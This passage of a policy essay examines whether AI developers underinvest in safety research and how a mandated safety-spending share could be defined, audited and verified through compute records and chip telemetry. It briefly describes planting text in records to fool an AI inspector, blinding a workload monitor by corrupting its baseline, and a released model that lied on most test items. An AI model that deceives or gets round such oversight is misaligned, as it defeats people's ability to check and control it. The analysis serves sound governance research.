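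Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the equations in general, so they used a computer to check their claims for many combinations of values. They don't calculate how much safety spending would be best for society. The companies in their model cannot learn from one another's safety research, so it leaves out one of the main reasons to expect underinvestment.

### Where other models disagree

Economic models differ on how adding companies to the race affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a company that drops out would still suffer in a disaster, so it may as well try to win. But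 in Polborn's earlier model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), disaster strikes if dangerous activity passes an unknown threshold, and adding competitors makes each one less reckless. In both models the danger comes from having rivals at all, so neither gives much reason to think an industry with several leading developers would be safe.

Self-interested companies may sometimes restrain themselves without a mandate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or pause while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both race if the risk of disaster is low, and both hold back if it is high, since neither wants to destroy its own future profits. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder when companies can hide what their newest systems can do, because a rival learns too late that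 it has fallen behind. The firms in this model do not pay for safety research, so the model can't show whether they would fund enough. But faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a further reason to fund more research.

Competition can also lead companies to delay releasing AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release it too early, but that a firm may instead wait to learn from its rivals' experience.

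For ordinary failures, the market may work better than it does in the race models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each gains customers when its own costs fall. The developer may still invest too little, because it must bargain over its fee and captures only part of the value it creates. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the developer would have even less chance of charging its customers for reducing those.

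Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from the AI Futures Project's example of three companies racing for 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and assumes that each puts 5 percent of its compute into safety. Raising every company's safety share to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 54 percent. Slowing all three to the pace that would be best for them jointly, so that the same progress takes 69 months, lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan does not offer these figures as forecasts, but they suggest that if racing is this dangerous, mandating safety research would reduce the risk much less than slowing down would.

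In each model, though, a rule for everyone achieves more than one company's voluntary caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down somewhat when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's scenario, rivals slow down only partially, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

### Competitive pressure in practice

People who play simplified versions of such races behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players tended to choose it after a rival just had. A company has more to lose than a volunteer in an experiment, but its managers face a similar temptation.

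Developers have described the pressure themselves. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make binding commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

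Gallagher reports similar strains at OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its own framework. A week after xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, it released a coding model that lied almost 72 percent of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply to coding models.

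These cases support the third premise, that a company loses ground by being cautious, but they are weaker evidence about research budgets. A company could break a promise to pause and still increase its spending on safety research, perhaps because it had decided not to pause.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known test of whether a developer would voluntarily set aside a share of its resources for safety research began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

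This was much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, because the base was fixed in July 2023 while the company kept buying chips. Many people misread it. Haykel, for example, describes it as 20 percent of the company's compute budget. Suppose OpenAI reserved a fifth of the machines it had that month for the whole four years, and its total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the industry. By July 2027, the reserved machines would make up less than 0.1 percent of its compute. Over the four years, they would supply less than half a percent of all the compute it used. The true figure could be several times higher if "secured" included chips on order, but it would still be far below 20 percent.

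The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. One passage linked it to the new team, but another said many teams would contribute to the work.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for compute and that "it was getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20 percent.

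Later in 2024, OpenAI wrote to a group of US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company. OpenAI described it as a "multi-year" commitment to "AI safety", whereas the original was a four-year commitment to aligning superintelligence. The broader description could include work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway to sell its products.

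The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet broken the literal promise. It does not appear to have published any account of the compute it has counted toward the promise so far. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise, and they would not be able to tell after the deadline either.

The episode is good evidence that a safety team can fail to get resources from its company even after the company has publicly pledged them. It is less clear that OpenAI underfunded safety research as a whole. Managers may have thought that other safety teams could use the chips better, although they never published figures to support this.

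### What developers disclose about their spending

Little has become public since then. None of the leading developers appears to publish regular figures for its safety budget, staff or compute, and none gave CBS News a number when it asked in 2025. Researchers have had to rely on assumptions instead. Gan assumes a safety share of 5 percent, and an illustration by Larsen and Dean puts all research other than capability research at 4 percent of compute.

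Even company accounts provide little information about spending on safety research. Gan could use one developer's accounts to separate the cost of serving paying customers from its other compute spending, but that other spending includes training, internal use and research of every kind.

The number of safety researchers would be a useful supplement, since some of the best work needs few chips. But two companies could count the same staff differently, depending on whether they included security engineers or the people who test each new product. Publication counts are a worse guide, because a company may keep its most useful safety work secret or publish many minor papers. Bengio and colleagues' estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI papers were about safety also covers universities as well as companies, and predates the industry's large growth since 2024.

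Recent promises by AI companies haven't closed the gap in safety research funding. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. According to Gan's paper on racing, the accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Audits of safety controls could reveal weak protections without showing how much the companies spend on research into better ones.

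### Reasons to doubt that developers underinvest

Developers have commercial reasons to do a good deal of safety research. Businesses want models that follow instructions, keep data private and don't embarrass them in front of customers. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and made chatbots much more useful. A company that stopped its agents from exceeding their instructions could sell those agents for more sensitive work.

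Some safety research has also moved into products. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense. Lindsey also reported that the team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. This shift may be wise if powerful AI is close, but it is also what one would expect if companies fund research more readily when they can use it soon.

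Developers also sometimes sacrifice speed and revenue for safety. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The decision gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fund better alignment methods, since a model that fails the tests earns no revenue.

The companies' legal form may also matter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board. The race models leave out such motives. But this duty does not require any particular level of safety research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic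 Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

Developers have good reasons to fund safety research that makes their next product easier to sell or release, so this evidence does not support a general claim that they neglect safety. The case that they underinvest is much stronger for research that would mainly protect outsiders, help competitors, or become useful only after several more generations of models. A mandate that counted both kinds equally could barely increase funding for the second, because companies could fill their quotas with the first.

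### The figures that would settle the question

If developers regularly reported their safety spending, staff and compute, using a common definition and with an independent check, measured figures would replace the assumed 4 and 5 percent. The quarterly filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes and the audited compute reports that Lifland proposes would provide some of this information. Companies should report longer-run research separately from commercial product testing, because the argument for a mandate is much stronger for the research.

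Spending totals alone would still not show underinvestment. A developer might spend 3 percent of its compute on safety because its managers reject good proposals, or because its researchers have run out of them. An auditor could tell which by examining what safety teams requested, what they received, and why managers refused the rest. Regular refusals of promising projects because the benefits would go to others or the work would delay a release would be direct evidence for the economic argument that developers underinvest in safety. If safety teams already had more compute than they could use well, the extra compute required by a higher quota would mostly be wasted.

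A record over several years would also show how companies respond to competition. If the race models are right, a developer's safety share should fall when a rival catches up and recover when the developer regains a comfortable lead. Comparing monthly figures from three or four companies with the dates of major releases would be a first test of this prediction. Companies could give the figures to a regulator in confidence, which would answer the objection that rivals might learn their plans.

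## Whether safety research can be told apart from capability research

A company that has to spend a set share on safety research will first try to count work it already pays for, and a spending floor adds little if most of that work qualifies. Work at either extreme is easy to classify as safety or capability research, but five kinds of work in between are much harder.

Training models on human feedback teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them the helpful assistants that customers pay for. Interpretability research can reveal why a model lies, but tracing a behavior to particular training examples can also help a company pick better examples for teaching the model to write code. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their methods may work on ordinary tasks too. Cybersecurity protects a model from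 both criminals and competitors. Monitoring a company's products catches misuse, but much of the cost may come from running the monitors, which isn't research.

### The researchers' purpose

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems. Many researchers would probably agree with this definition, but it is broad enough to include work on bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and economic damage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the breadth an advantage, because funders can then judge every effort by the harm it prevents. They also show that people in the field often have something narrower in mind, such as catastrophes caused by future systems. A legislature could limit the definition to serious harm and still define the research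 by its purpose.

All five hard cases would qualify if the company sincerely meant to prevent harm. But outsiders cannot observe a company's intentions, which are usually mixed. A large part of product development would qualify if the rule counted any work partly meant to prevent harm. Requiring harm prevention to be the main purpose would mean an auditor had to rank the motives of people who may never have ranked them themselves.

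An auditor could more easily check what a project is supposed to demonstrate. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average, while safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do, even in the worst case. For a safety claim, a score of 99.9 percent is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed. So a human-feedback project would count as capability research if it reports how often users prefer the new model, and as safety research if it reports how attackers still got bomb-making instructions out of it.

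This works well for human feedback and defenses against attack, but badly for dangerous-capability tests, which are meant to show what a model can do, and for interpretability, which often explains a behavior without ruling anything out.

### A list of topics

A law could instead list the research topics that count as safety research. The most widely supported candidate is the list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to it. Its stated aim is to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The list covers technical research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release, but it leaves out policy research.

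With a list, companies and auditors know in advance what qualifies. But Song and colleagues wrote theirs to set research priorities, and they don't claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's. As a legal standard, their list would be broad. It includes interpretability, ways of turning human feedback into automated stand-ins for human judgment, and methods for predicting what data a model needs to learn a particular behavior. Those prediction methods would be useful for teaching a model almost anything. The list also includes reducing false statements, which any company that sells a chatbot already has reason to pay for.

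The list also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, though Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

One listed cybersecurity topic is how to stop outsiders from copying a model by training another model on its answers. This could keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, and it would certainly protect the developer's revenue. Researchers also disagree about whether security is part of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as safety, but argues for separating the two fields and treating work on adversaries and cryptographic defenses as security. If a statute funded only "safety" and a court adopted that division, defenses against people who trick a model into helping with an attack might not qualify.

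The list includes research into better ways to monitor users and systems, but a company would be tempted to also count the chips that run its existing monitors. If a developer with one million chips used 35,000 of them to monitor its products, counting those chips would meet 70 percent of a 5 percent floor (50,000 chips) without any research.

### Measured effect

A regulator could judge research by its effect on a model, regardless of its intent or topic. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of whether the usual measures of safety can be separated from capability. The paper defines safetywashing as presenting capability progress as safety progress.

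The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of test results that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component), and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

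| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Wins users' votes against other models | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Resists attacks written by people to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
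| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on honesty.

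They also found that plausible arguments predicted the results poorly. Correlations with capability varied widely among tests of resistance to deliberately difficult inputs, even though this sounds like a single safety property. ANLI, an older benchmark, had a correlation of 81.5 percent, while three tests with newer attacks had correlations between −28 and −43 percent.

On this evidence, training on human feedback looks much like capability research, at least when developers judge it by what people prefer. Removing a model's knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons looks like the opposite. More capable models know more of what an attacker needs, so progress takes deliberate work. The study omits interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Classifying work by its measured effect on models also suits dangerous-capability tests, product monitors and the security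 of a company's own network poorly, because these can prevent a great deal of harm without changing the model.

The study is also limited as a basis for law because it classifies benchmarks, not research projects. A new training method could make a model more honest without making it more capable, and the improvement might still appear on TruthfulQA. To detect this, a regulator would compare the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, since anyone can get a better score by using a more capable model. A regulator could require the comparisons, but a company would then learn whether its spending counted only after the money was gone, and a well-designed project that found nothing would earn no credit. That would discourage the uncertain, long-run research that companies are already most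 likely to neglect.

In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, a reader called nostalgebraist asked the meaning of "slope", which the paper uses alongside correlation without defining it in its methods. The distinction matters for a regulator because the correlation can be high even when weak and strong models get nearly the same score. A company would then raise its score only slightly by making its model more capable, and targeted safety work could still produce most of any large improvement.

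Later studies make it doubtful that safety can be reduced to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and finds that they measure three separate abilities, one of which is strictness in refusing requests. Models that do well on tests of refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that sound harmful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that, among 56 benchmarks, those with the same capability label rank models consistently, while those with the same safety label do not. The paper doesn't attribute this to bad design, since a concept such as fairness or honesty may have several parts. For AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) puts the median correlation between benchmarks at only 22 percent.

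Some safety measures are largely separate from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between safety and general quality. A regulator could combine several such measures, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and companies would then direct their research at whichever was cheapest to improve.

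### Publication, and how the four definitions compare

Compulsory publication, which the AI Futures Project prefers, makes it unnecessary to decide what research is for. It works best for human feedback and interpretability, because rivals would share any commercial gain, but badly for the other three cases, because part of their value depends on secrecy. If a company publishes its test questions, developers can train later models on the answers. People who want to misuse a model can also evade its monitor more easily if they know how it works.

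| Hard case | Purpose | Topic list | Measured effect | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Qualifies if preventing harm is the aim | Qualifies | Mostly resembles capability research | Qualifies, and rivals share the gains |
| Interpretability that improves training | Depends on which aim comes first | Qualifies | Lacked established benchmarks in 2024 | Qualifies if the company reveals the improvement |
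| Dangerous-capability tests | Qualify | Qualify | No change to the model | May spoil the test or help attackers |
| Cybersecurity | Qualifies in part | Qualifies in part | Only defenses inside the model register | May help attackers |
| Monitoring of products | Qualifies, though much of it is routine | Only research on better methods | No change to the model | Helps people avoid the monitor |

None of the definitions handles all five cases well. The topic list is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to exploit. The definition based on measured effect is the hardest to exploit, but it leaves out much of the field.

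### What Chinese firms did at a spending threshold

The best evidence on relabelling comes from outside the AI industry. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2021) studied a program that gave firms a large tax cut if they spent enough on research.

From 2008, a qualifying firm paid corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25 percent. To qualify, a small firm had to spend at least 6 percent of its sales on research, a medium-sized firm 4 percent and a large firm 3 percent. Firms of every size also had to employ enough graduates, sell high-tech products and pass a special audit. A firm just below its spending threshold could gain a lot by reporting slightly more research.

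Chen and colleagues examined tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. An unusually large number of firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size group, and there was no clustering at the other groups' thresholds. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates before 2008, showed no clustering until the reform ended those rates. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the clustering. Among firms close enough to the threshold to respond, the program raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25 percent at large firms, 17 percent at medium-sized ones and 10 percent at small ones.

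Some of the increase in reported research was not real. Chinese accounting rules place research under administrative expenses, alongside office equipment and business travel. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at each threshold, where firms reported just enough research to qualify. For large firms, the drop came to 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Firms had most likely relabeled ordinary costs as research. The study found no sign that firms understated their sales to reach the threshold, perhaps because the tax office had invoices from their business partners.

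Chen and colleagues estimated how much firms relabelled by fitting a model to the data for large firms. In the model, each firm chooses between doing more research and misreporting other costs as research. Among firms that responded to the program, relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Firms with the fewest good research opportunities relabelled most. But the program also increased real research, by 16.4 percent at the median responding firm.

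Relabelling made up 24.2 percent of all the research spending these firms reported, and a larger share of the *increase*. For example, if a firm reported 100 million yuan and relabelled the average share, about 24 million of that was relabelled and 76 million was real research. If its real research had the median rise, it grew from about 65 million, so relabelling made up more than two-thirds of the 35 million increase. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines an average with a median.

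The estimate also assumes that the drop in other expenses reflects misreporting. Some firms may have cut those expenses to pay for research, or begun to count research they had overlooked. Assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine barely changed the study's other main estimates.

### How far the Chinese result carries over

Relabelling would probably be easier for AI developers than it was for the Chinese firms, which had to pass off something like travel as research. A developer would only have to pass off one research project as another, carried out by the same people on the same chips. It might just rewrite the project's description. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to accept whatever a safety team releases as safety research, so a developer could also move a respected safety researcher onto a product problem.

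A spending floor would also apply to companies that don't want to comply, whereas Chinese firms could ignore the program and pay the normal tax rate. But a law on frontier developers might cover only a dozen companies, so auditors could examine each one far more closely than Chinese officials could examine thousands of manufacturers.

The Chinese average illustrates how much relabelling could weaken a mandate, though it is not a forecast. Suppose a developer with a research budget of $10 billion spends $500 million on safety, and a new law requires 10 percent. The company reports $1 billion. If 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, its real safety spending has risen by $258 million instead of $500 million. If 42.3 percent is relabelled, it has risen by only $77 million.

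Auditors could look for the same pattern that exposed the Chinese firms. If a company's safety spending jumps when the law takes effect, and its spending on product quality or security falls by a similar amount, it has probably reclassified some of that work as safety research. To check, auditors would need to know how the company classified its work before the law. Even then, frequent reorganizations could make the change hard to see.

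The study also helps in choosing between a threshold and a tax credit like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. If firms report honestly, its simulations show that a credit produces extra research at a much lower cost in lost tax than a threshold does. With relabelling at the Chinese level, the threshold is cheaper, because officials can concentrate on the firms that apply instead of checking every firm that claims a credit. The two cost the same when relabelling under the credit is about 14 percent. The threshold's advantage in checking firms might be small for AI, where either policy would involve only a few large companies.

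### Narrower definitions, outside review and discounts

The simplest way to limit relabelling is to count fewer activities as safety research. A legislature could exclude running monitors, doing tests that other laws already require, securing the company's own network, and human-feedback training judged only by what users prefer. Some useful work would no longer count, but companies have good reasons to do most of it anyway.

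A short list of approved topics would be stricter still, but it would go out of date. Ren and colleagues point out that some safety problems disappear as models improve while others get worse, and they recommend regular reassessment of benchmarks. The Singapore Conference on AI (2025) calls its list a "living document". An agency that can revise its rules every year should therefore keep the list, because amending a statute takes much longer. A narrow list also works better with a low spending floor. A developer could probably meet a 5 percent floor with work that almost everyone would call safety research, but to meet a floor of one third it might also have to count much of the ambiguous work.

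Independent experts could also review the larger projects before they start. Chen and colleagues suggest that advance registration and audits may have reduced relabelling in China. Applications for AI projects could include a short statement of likely side effects, including any capability gains. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends something similar for technical papers on alignment, because a method that gives developers finer control over a model may give the same control to people who want to misuse it.

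Reviewers who see only a proposal can easily be wrong, though, because the finding that plausible arguments predict measurements poorly applies to them as much as to researchers. They would need to compare the results of a sample of projects with what the company had promised. They also could not approve every experiment at a company that starts new ones each day, so the rule would need a minimum project size, and auditors would have to watch for large projects split into small ones.

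Reviewers could discount a project by its spillover instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, so that a $100 million project whose results are 40 percent useful for capabilities counts as $60 million. This would be more precise than the AI Futures Project's alternative design, in which the government adjusts the whole floor for spillover. It would also help with additionality, because companies are more likely to fund a project without a mandate the more it improves their products. Measuring spillover also matters because, in Gan's simulations, committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless the research also advances capabilities.

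But the spillover may appear only years later. When researchers first trained models on human feedback, a reviewer could hardly have predicted how much the method would improve chatbots. A discount also discourages the development of useful safety methods, the ones companies adopt most readily. Reviewers might do better to give full, half or no credit than a precise percentage that nobody could justify.

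## Whether a required share can be measured and enforced

Once a legislature has defined safety research, it still has to measure the base, meaning the total from which the required share is calculated. A company can meet a spending floor by doing more safety research or by making that total look smaller.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the most useful guidance on measuring the base. The paper addresses laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Developers want to make their totals look small under these laws, just as they would under a spending floor, so most of the paper's seven principles apply to a spending floor too.

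| Principle | Gaming or side effect it prevents |
|---|---|
| Count all the cost and compute that a project uses | Leaving out discarded versions, data preparation, or a larger model used to teach a smaller one |
| Leave out free, open resources made by others | Releasing a half-finished model openly and then treating it as free, if the developer's own recent releases still count |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Cutting safety work to stay below a threshold |
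| Allow reasonable estimates | Omitting a purchased service because its exact compute is unknown |
| Require itemized reports that auditors can check | Hiding doubtful estimates and exemptions inside one total |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Replacing expensive human-written data with compute-heavy machine-written data, or the reverse, to stay below a single limit |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Exploiting rules that new methods have made obsolete |

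The first principle matters most. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded versions and repeated computations, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole.

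The third principle doesn't suit a spending floor. If the base excludes safety research, a company that relabels a $100 million project as safety research raises its safety spending and shrinks its base at the same time. It is simpler to keep all research in the base and count the safety part towards the required share.

### One developer, six answers

The table uses the earlier example of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, including $500 million on safety. Each row adds one item to those in the rows above it.

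| What the rule counts | Base | Safety spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful work on the company's own chips | $2.5 billion | $250 million | 10.0% |
| Rented chips | $4.5 billion | $270 million | 6.0% |
| Failed and abandoned runs | $5.5 billion | $300 million | 5.5% |
| Subsidiaries | $6.5 billion | $300 million | 4.6% |
| Staff pay | $8.5 billion | $460 million | 5.4% |
| Inference used inside research | $10 billion | $500 million | 5.0% |

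The company does the same research in every row, but under a 10 percent floor it complies in the first row and falls $500 million short in the last. If the law counted only chips the company owns, it could also raise its share by moving capability research to rented chips.

Casper and colleagues would count rented chips, failed runs and work done by formal partners, but their definition of development leaves out human labor. Leaving it out makes sense in a law that uses compute to estimate how dangerous a model is. Under a spending floor, however, a company would get no credit for hiring safety researchers.

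The House's *FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) contains a broader definition that a legislature could borrow. It covers money paid for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts or tax returns, so a company couldn't shrink the total by recording a cost as a long-term investment. But if the definition covers chip purchases, that total could jump in any year the company builds a large data center. A spending floor would work better if it spread the cost of chips over the years the company uses them.

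The last row of the table will probably grow fastest, because models are doing more of the research. It is also hard to measure, because customers and researchers can share the same machines. The company would have to record who requested each job.

### Reports, whistleblowers and auditors

The cheapest check is to have companies report their own figures and to punish false reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, American and British approaches to AI have relied on self-reported compute, without an independent technical way to verify it. A report can cover everything a regulator wants to know, including the purpose of each project, but the company decides what to write.

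The threat of punishment may still be enough within one country. In the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) think that domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. A government can demand a company's documents and question its staff, which it can't do to a rival state.

Employees can reveal what the documents leave out. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with potential whistleblowers, along with legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. California's SB 53 already protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, according to Fist and colleagues. That protection might cover employees who expose a false report on safety spending,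 but a mandate should say so explicitly. Whistleblowers are especially useful for judging the purpose of an experiment, since an engineer usually knows why her team is running it, though she is less likely to know how the company uses the rest of its chips.

Auditors could check the totals in a company's compute records against its chip purchases and electricity bills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system and see little confidential information. At the second, they see records of how the company allocates compute, read samples of training logs and interview staff from several departments. Brundage and colleagues expected audits of this kind to be possible by mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

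Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. Auditors at the third level would stay for years and could examine anything that concerned them. Auditors at the fourth would monitor the company continuously for signs of deception. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It proposes giving auditors the same access as privileged employees, and thinks they could enforce a domestic rule if the government backed them. Part of the disagreement is about what auditors would have to do. Brundage and colleagues want them to assess all the serious risks a company creates, whereas a compute share requires them to confirm a few percentages. Employee-level access would let auditors read the code and discussions behind a project, so they could judge its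 purpose better than an accountant could. But companies keep secrets from most of their employees, and could keep them from auditors too.

AI systems might do some of this work with less risk to trade secrets. Fist and colleagues describe an AI inspector that would examine a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the rule, and then have its memory erased. A company might plant text in its records to fool the inspector, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the inspector alone.

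### Cloud records and measurements of chips

Cloud providers' records would be harder for an AI developer to falsify. To bill customers, providers already track which chips each one rents and for how long, and many also monitor power and network use. Ansari considers these records usable now. They show how much compute a developer rents, and software can often detect from them whether the developer is training a model. In cooperative tests, such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy.

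But cloud providers' records don't cover a developer's own data centers, and no single provider sees what a company rents from the others. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so its records wouldn't be independent evidence about its own research.

Researchers have made rapid progress in 2026 on measuring what chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes software that detects training from readings built into Nvidia chips, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, although it did worse on some kinds of disguised training. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data, but they pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so a regulator would need hardware that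 prevents tampering.

An auditor can avoid that problem by attaching a sensor to the chip's power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, they could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy. The auditor needs physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence in the data center.

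Both of these methods learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work a company had declared, and had a monitor flag anything that looked different. On a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a small model on a single chip. Kimpson also found that a company can blind the monitor without setting off any alarm by interfering with the initial recording.

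Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem at full scale. If 700,000 chips serving customers each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a regulator would receive about 80,000 an hour. The regulator could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips whose activity changes at the same time, as it would in a large training run, but nobody appears to have tested that approach on a frontier developer's data center.

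The table combines Ansari's ratings from April 2026 with the later experiments and the assessment by Fist and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Amount of rented compute | In use |
| Data center power meters | Rough total of all computing | In use |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | Possible now, but takes many staff |
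| Built-in chip readings | Training or inference | Tested on nine chip types; needs protection from tampering |
| External current sensors | Training or inference | Tested on single chips |
| Rerunning a sample of jobs | Whether a job matches the company's records | Still in development |
| Meters built into chips | Number of operations performed | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a company produced a model | Early research |

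Ansari cites estimates that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about another four years to spread widely. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. A mandate that takes effect in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on records and auditors.

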